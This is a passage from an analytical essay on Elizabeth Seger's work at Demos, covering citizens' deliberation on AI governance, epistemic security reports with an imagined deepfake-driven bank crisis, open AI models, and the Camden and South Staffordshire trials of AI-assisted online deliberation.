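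Chwalisz has more hope for local government, where she sees more than 150 examples of cities and regions governing AI in their own way. Local bodies know local conditions, and residents can see what came of their advice. Waves, the trial Demos is involved in, also works at this level. A city council can decide whether its own staff use a chatbot, but it has no say over whether a company publishes the weights of a frontier model.

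### Power and organised interests

Some political scientists object to the method itself, arguing that small groups chosen by lottery treat politics as a calm discussion among individuals, when much of it is a contest between organised groups with conflicting interests. Parties, unions and social movements last for years, bargain, build loyalty and can make trouble for a government that ignores them, while a panel disbands after it reports and cannot make anyone act.

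Doctors and scientists at first dominated a dispute over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, but patients and donor families forced their way into the argument. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The people involved kept at it because the outcome affected their own lives.

This objection is largely right about power. The People's Panel impressed its audience, but nobody had to follow its recommendations. The objection is weaker as an argument against using lotteries at all. Companies are the best-organised interests in AI, and many of the people AI will affect have no organisation to speak for them. A lottery gives some of those people a seat on a panel. The critics accept that citizens' panels can play a useful supporting role, and that long-lasting assemblies would do better than brief ones. The standing assembly that the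 Edinburgh report recommends would partly meet their concern.

Tennison and Davies, who helped run the People's Panel, already combine the two approaches. They want unions, patient associations, school governing boards and community groups to hold their own discussions about AI, and to take collective action when the organisations introducing it won't listen. For example, the panel proposed that employers pay into a fund for retraining workers, but the panel ended after four days. A union could raise the same proposal every time it negotiated with an employer.

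## Her work at Demos: policy reports and a trial of online deliberation

At Demos, Seger worked mainly on the reliable information that public deliberation needs, while her colleagues worked on making deliberation affordable to run, through an online trial called Waves.

Seger does not seem to have called for a citizens' assembly or a public consultation on AI in any Demos text. She supported such methods in interviews while she worked there, but the clearest call from Demos came from Hannah Perry. According to Computing's *Breaking the doom loop*, Perry argued at the launch of a parliamentary briefing that government should involve citizens at key points in governing AI. She thought this would help with the heated debates that have held up policy on copyright, chatbot safety and digital ID.

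### Information as a condition of deliberation

Seger was interested in epistemic security before she joined Demos. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* that a democratic society needs reliable information to act together, whether against a pandemic or a slower problem such as climate change.

Deliberation depends on reliable information in the same way. The members of a citizens' assembly have some protection, because they can question experts in person and compare the answers. Everybody else hears about the assembly through the news and social media. If a faked recording seemed to show an AI company secretly coaching the members, many people might reject the result, however careful the discussion had been. The assembly would then lose its legitimacy, which is Seger's main reason for wanting one. Demos has also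 published a guest report that makes this connection directly. *Verification, Deliberation, Accountability* (Higgins and Martin, 2025) argues that democracy works only when people can see and trust all three.

Demos applied the idea to British policy in *Epistemic security 2029* (2025). The paper traces the country's weakness to the mass digitisation of communication, a weakened news industry, foreign influence and gaps in regulation. It recommends:

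- a new analysis of present and future threats
- clearer responsibility for epistemic security within government
- new and updated regulation
- media policy that supports the domestic supply of information a democracy needs
- safer elections, with a way to call out suspected foreign influence, better protection for candidates against online threats, and limits on political advertising

APO, an Australian library of policy papers, lists the paper on its page *Jamie Hancock*, and a similar page lists it under Perry's name. Seger's part in it is unconfirmed, so the proposals are best credited to Demos. All five are for the government to carry out. They could improve the information people use when they deliberate, but they would not give the public any new influence over decisions.

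### Four invented crises

Seger's contribution is easier to establish for the report that followed in January 2026, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026). Its library record lists only her, but the cover also lists Sam Stockwell, Tyrees Calnan, Henry Ajder, Jamie Hancock and Hannah Perry as authors. The full list appears in *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations.

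The report is based on workshops that Demos ran in September 2025 with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Thirty experts from industry, universities and government mapped how citizens, attackers, platforms and public bodies would affect one another in four imagined crises. They then added possible interventions to the maps to see where each might help.

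Seger described one of the crises, a financial crash, in her February 2026 article:

1. Hostile states spread exaggerated but believable stories about British banks over a long period.
2. Thieves take small sums from real bank accounts.
3. The attackers present the thefts as evidence of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances.
4. Panic spreads through messaging apps and deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
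5. Banking systems fail as customers rush to move their money.
6. One bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, which people take as proof of a general collapse.

In the other three, deepfakes are used to blame a minority for a chemical attack by the far right, corrupted digital records undermine the courts, and a foreign power exploits Britain's dependence on its technology.

Seger argues that every step of the crash has some basis in reality, and this is the method's main strength. The method can also expose practical gaps. For example, a group working through the fourth step might find that nobody had decided whether the bank, the Treasury or the platform should respond to a deepfake on a Saturday night.

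But a story made of plausible steps can still be very unlikely. If each of the six steps had an even chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole sequence would have a one in 64 chance. Seger's best precedent also supports a calmer reading. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led Metro Bank customers to withdraw money, but the bank remained solvent. Rumours can clearly start a bank run, but inventing a scenario in which they bring down a financial system doesn't show whether they could.

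Seger says that similar exercises have predicted communication failures during Covid and events like the 2024 riots after the Southport attack. According to distillations/constellations, a 2018 scenario featured a global pandemic, with speculation about its origin and a flood of disinformation. This is impressive, but epidemiologists had been warning of a pandemic for years. Judging the method as a forecasting tool would also require knowing how many of its other scenarios have not come true.

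The experts found seven areas for government action that mattered in all four crises: local news, media literacy, ways to verify where content came from, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis rules for online platforms, and the government's own preparedness. This agreement is less impressive because the organisers had built all four crises around failures of information. A workshop also can't show that an intervention works. For local news, a better test would compare how a false rumour spreads in towns with and without a local newspaper.

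Public deliberation is not one of the seven areas. That is reasonable for a report about emergencies, when there may be no time to convene a panel. A panel could still help beforehand, for example by deciding how far to restrict free expression in order to slow a false rumour during a riot.

### Whether openness fits her earlier caution

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, supported Demos's 2025 report *The Open Dividend*. Seger's part in this report is unconfirmed too. According to Mozilla, the report urges Britain to give people more open access to AI models, datasets, computing power and safety tools. Britain can't outspend the United States or China on AI, but it can gain from collaboration. Openness would make AI cheaper to adopt, allow more scrutiny of how developers build it, and make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers.

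Mozilla backs this up with a McKinsey survey of more than 700 businesses, which Mozilla also supported. Half were using open-source AI somewhere in their systems, and more than three-quarters expected to use more. The survey is decent evidence that businesses want open AI, but it offers little evidence on whether a national strategy would make Britain richer or safer.

Most of the proposal fits Seger's earlier view, cautious about frontier models and relaxed about smaller ones. Sharing computing power or a tool for testing models carries little of the risk that worried her. Datasets vary more, since data on dangerous viruses may be harmful to share, unlike a collection of road signs.

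Mozilla and Seger may disagree about open models. Mozilla welcomes their growing capability, whereas Seger becomes more cautious as models become more capable. In her March 2024 Carnegie Council interview with Wallach, she said that the usual comparison with open-source software might not hold. Attackers can find flaws in ordinary open-source software, but the community can usually fix them just as quickly. Flaws in an AI model may be equally easy to exploit and much harder to fix, because researchers don't yet know how to make models reliably safe.

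A strategy of openness is compatible with her view if it allows for withholding a dangerous model, but Mozilla mentions no such exception in its summary. An earlier report by Demos and Mozilla was more explicit about balancing the benefits of openness against the risks. According to OpenMined's *Open Horizons*, the report drew on an expert workshop in June 2024, and its recommendations included outside oversight and technical methods for examining both closed and open models. OpenMined is enthusiastic about the report, but it develops such methods and sent someone to the workshop.

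### Making deliberation cheaper

Other people at Demos lead its wider programme on public participation. *Citizens' White Paper* (Levin, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) argues for involving the public in government policymaking. Demos produced it with Involve, a public participation charity, and the two organisations discussed the issues with 34 members of the public. Miriam Levin, the paper's first author, also co-leads Waves.

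Levin explained in *Democracy, tech, people and power* why councils need a cheaper way to give people a say in local decisions. Only 23% of people feel they have a say in decisions about their local area, while 50% want one. Citizens' assemblies can provide it, but they cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, more than most councils can afford. Waves is a €1 million attempt, funded by Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, to do something similar with AI and online tools. It alternates between a process open to everyone and deliberation by a small representative panel.

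Camden, a borough in London, tried it first. The subject was adult social care, the help with daily life that people may need because of age, illness or disability. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases:

| Phase | Dates | Residents | Task | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September–October 2025 | Over 1,200 | Say what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care | Remesh |
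| 2 | November–December 2025 | 41 | Learn about care, rank priorities and suggest actions | Zoom, PSi |
| 3 | January–February 2026 | Over 550 | Comment on the findings so far | Remesh |
| 4 | February–March 2026 | 30 | Agree what to expect from each part of the care system | Zoom |

The first phase took residents 11 minutes on average. It reached many people whom councils rarely hear from. Of the participants, 59% had never taken part in a council decision, and 60% had no caring responsibilities. But only 29% were men, even though Camden had made a particular effort to reach them.

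For the second phase, the Sortition Foundation randomly selected 50 people to reflect the borough's population, drawing from nearly 800 who had completed the first phase and said they were interested in doing more. Of those selected, 41 took part. Levin had originally planned a panel of 100. Everyone on Camden's panel had already chosen to take part once, whereas a normal citizens' assembly also invites people who would never answer a council survey.

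Over three online sessions, the panel heard from experts and ranked ten priorities, with choice and control over one's care at the top. Members then proposed 142 actions, which the organisers condensed to 71. Bringing more care in-house, so that the council provides it directly, came first in the vote. But members had only ten minutes for each round of discussion, and some may never have discussed all the ideas. Camden Council calls the ranking premature. Nobody had checked the ideas against existing services before the vote, and the council found that it was already doing most of what the panel suggested.

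The organisers then took a summary back to the wider public. Of the 1,123 people who began the phase 3 survey, 564 finished it, and about a quarter of the participants had also taken part in phase 1. Local charities and community groups also commented, and thought the panel had paid too little attention to preventing people from needing care.

### What the panel agreed

Thirty of the 41 members returned for the final phase. Over 12 hours they discussed funding and wrote down what residents should be able to expect from individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. They had agreed to treat 73% support as consensus. Each of the five sets of expectations received between 83% and 97%, or roughly 25 to 29 people if all 30 voted.

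The high figures partly reflect how the expectations were worded. They include "Fair Pay & Career Progression" for care workers and "Fair & Sustainable Funding" from central government. Hardly anyone is against fair funding, but people disagree about whether the money should come from higher taxes, cuts elsewhere or the sale of an older person's house, and the headings don't specify which. The headings for the council also don't mention bringing care in-house, which was the panel's top choice in December and is a much more contentious idea.

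Members nevertheless took the process seriously and seem to have learned from it. In the final survey, 93% called the results a fair reflection of the discussion, and 83% said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. The 11 people who had dropped out may have been less satisfied, although Camden says most of them left because of changes in their lives.

On 6 July 2026 the council's cabinet noted the findings, according to the official record in Open Government Network's *We Care* (2026). It also agreed to promote them to national policymakers and suggested a debate in the full council. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the paper behind this decision, says the results will inform a new care strategy due for approval in 2027. The council also planned to submit them to a national commission on social care and to tell participants in autumn 2026 what it had done with their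 advice. These steps are sensible, but the decision committed the council to very little.

### What the AI contributed

Seger had been hopeful about this use of AI before Waves began. In the Carnegie Council interview, she imagined online platforms where an AI moderator would help consolidate and summarise ideas from large numbers of people. She called it "sort of an 'out there' idea" but said many groups were working on it.

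An experiment published later that year gives her some support. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system to mediate between people who disagreed about social and political issues. Participants wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted a statement of what they had in common, then revised it after they criticised it. The 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. Their views also tended to converge. The result suggests that AI can write a good summary of a group's common ground, which is an important part of what Seger had in mind. Because people can converge on a mistake, it doesn't show that the group would make a better decision.

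The Camden trial was much less encouraging about AI. It used three tools with AI features:

- **Remesh** showed residents one another's answers and predicted how they would vote on answers they hadn't seen. Camden did not use the predictions, because technical questions remained unresolved.
- **PSi** moved people between small audio discussions and was supposed to reduce the need for facilitators. Staff still had to facilitate and to check the AI's analysis by hand, and participants found Zoom easier.
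- **KnowMore** answered questions from a fixed collection of trusted documents. Very few people used it.

For the last phase, the organisers dropped PSi and KnowMore and held everything on Zoom.

The experiment with facilitators had more mixed results. A trained facilitator guided some discussions, while in others the participants ran the discussion themselves and the software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that between 83% and 93% of participants, depending on the session, felt they had opportunities to share their views in the self-run discussions. But there were many silences, especially from quieter people. One participant said that two others had hardly spoken and seemed nervous. Some people found the discussions too long, though they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes.

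These findings are consistent, because people can have an opportunity to speak without using it. This matters for deliberation because, if the two nervous members had experience of poor care, the group lost knowledge it needed, even if both ticked "agree" afterwards. Demos concluded that it was still unclear whether groups could do without facilitators.

The Camden trial is therefore better evidence for online deliberation than for AI. The panel relied mostly on Zoom, paid participants and human facilitators, and outreach through community groups brought in the crowd. Some residents said they could take part only because it was online, while others found the technology a barrier. The council still prefers meetings that are at least partly in person.

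The savings are also uncertain. Camden's delivery budget was only £31,500, far below the cost of a typical citizens' assembly. But this excluded evaluation and the time Camden and Demos staff spent planning the project and leading the sessions, so another council could not expect to repeat the exercise for that sum. There seems to be no independent evaluation so far, and New Local, which is responsible for drawing out the lessons, is a partner in Waves.

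### South Staffordshire and public control of AI

The second trial, in South Staffordshire, may be a harder test. According to South Staffordshire Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire*, the district must plan for around 12,000 new homes by 2045, along with business sites, schools and green spaces. Almost everyone in Camden could support better care, but new houses have to be built near people who may not want them. If a South Staffordshire panel reached 83% agreement on actual sites, that would be more impressive than Camden's result.

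The process again has four phases, and the third ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026, according to South Staffordshire Council. Final results do not seem to be available yet. In *Planning tomorrow, together*, Wheaton Aston Parish Council invited residents to use a platform called Comhairle. Camden had not used it, so the organisers have apparently changed at least some of the technology.

Waves uses AI as a tool for local democracy, and the residents' decisions are about care and housing, so neither trial puts AI under public control. Camden has come closer to that in other work. According to Computing, it worked with panels of residents on a Data Charter, a set of principles for how the council uses data and AI. In July 2025 it also held two workshops where residents saw some of the technology for mass participation and suggested conditions for the council's use of AI. They wanted accurate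 data, openness about how the tools worked, and attention to the environmental cost.

Seger argues that people should have this kind of influence over technology that affects them. Even here their influence was limited, because Demos chose which tools to try in Waves. Camden Council says it was not involved in that decision.
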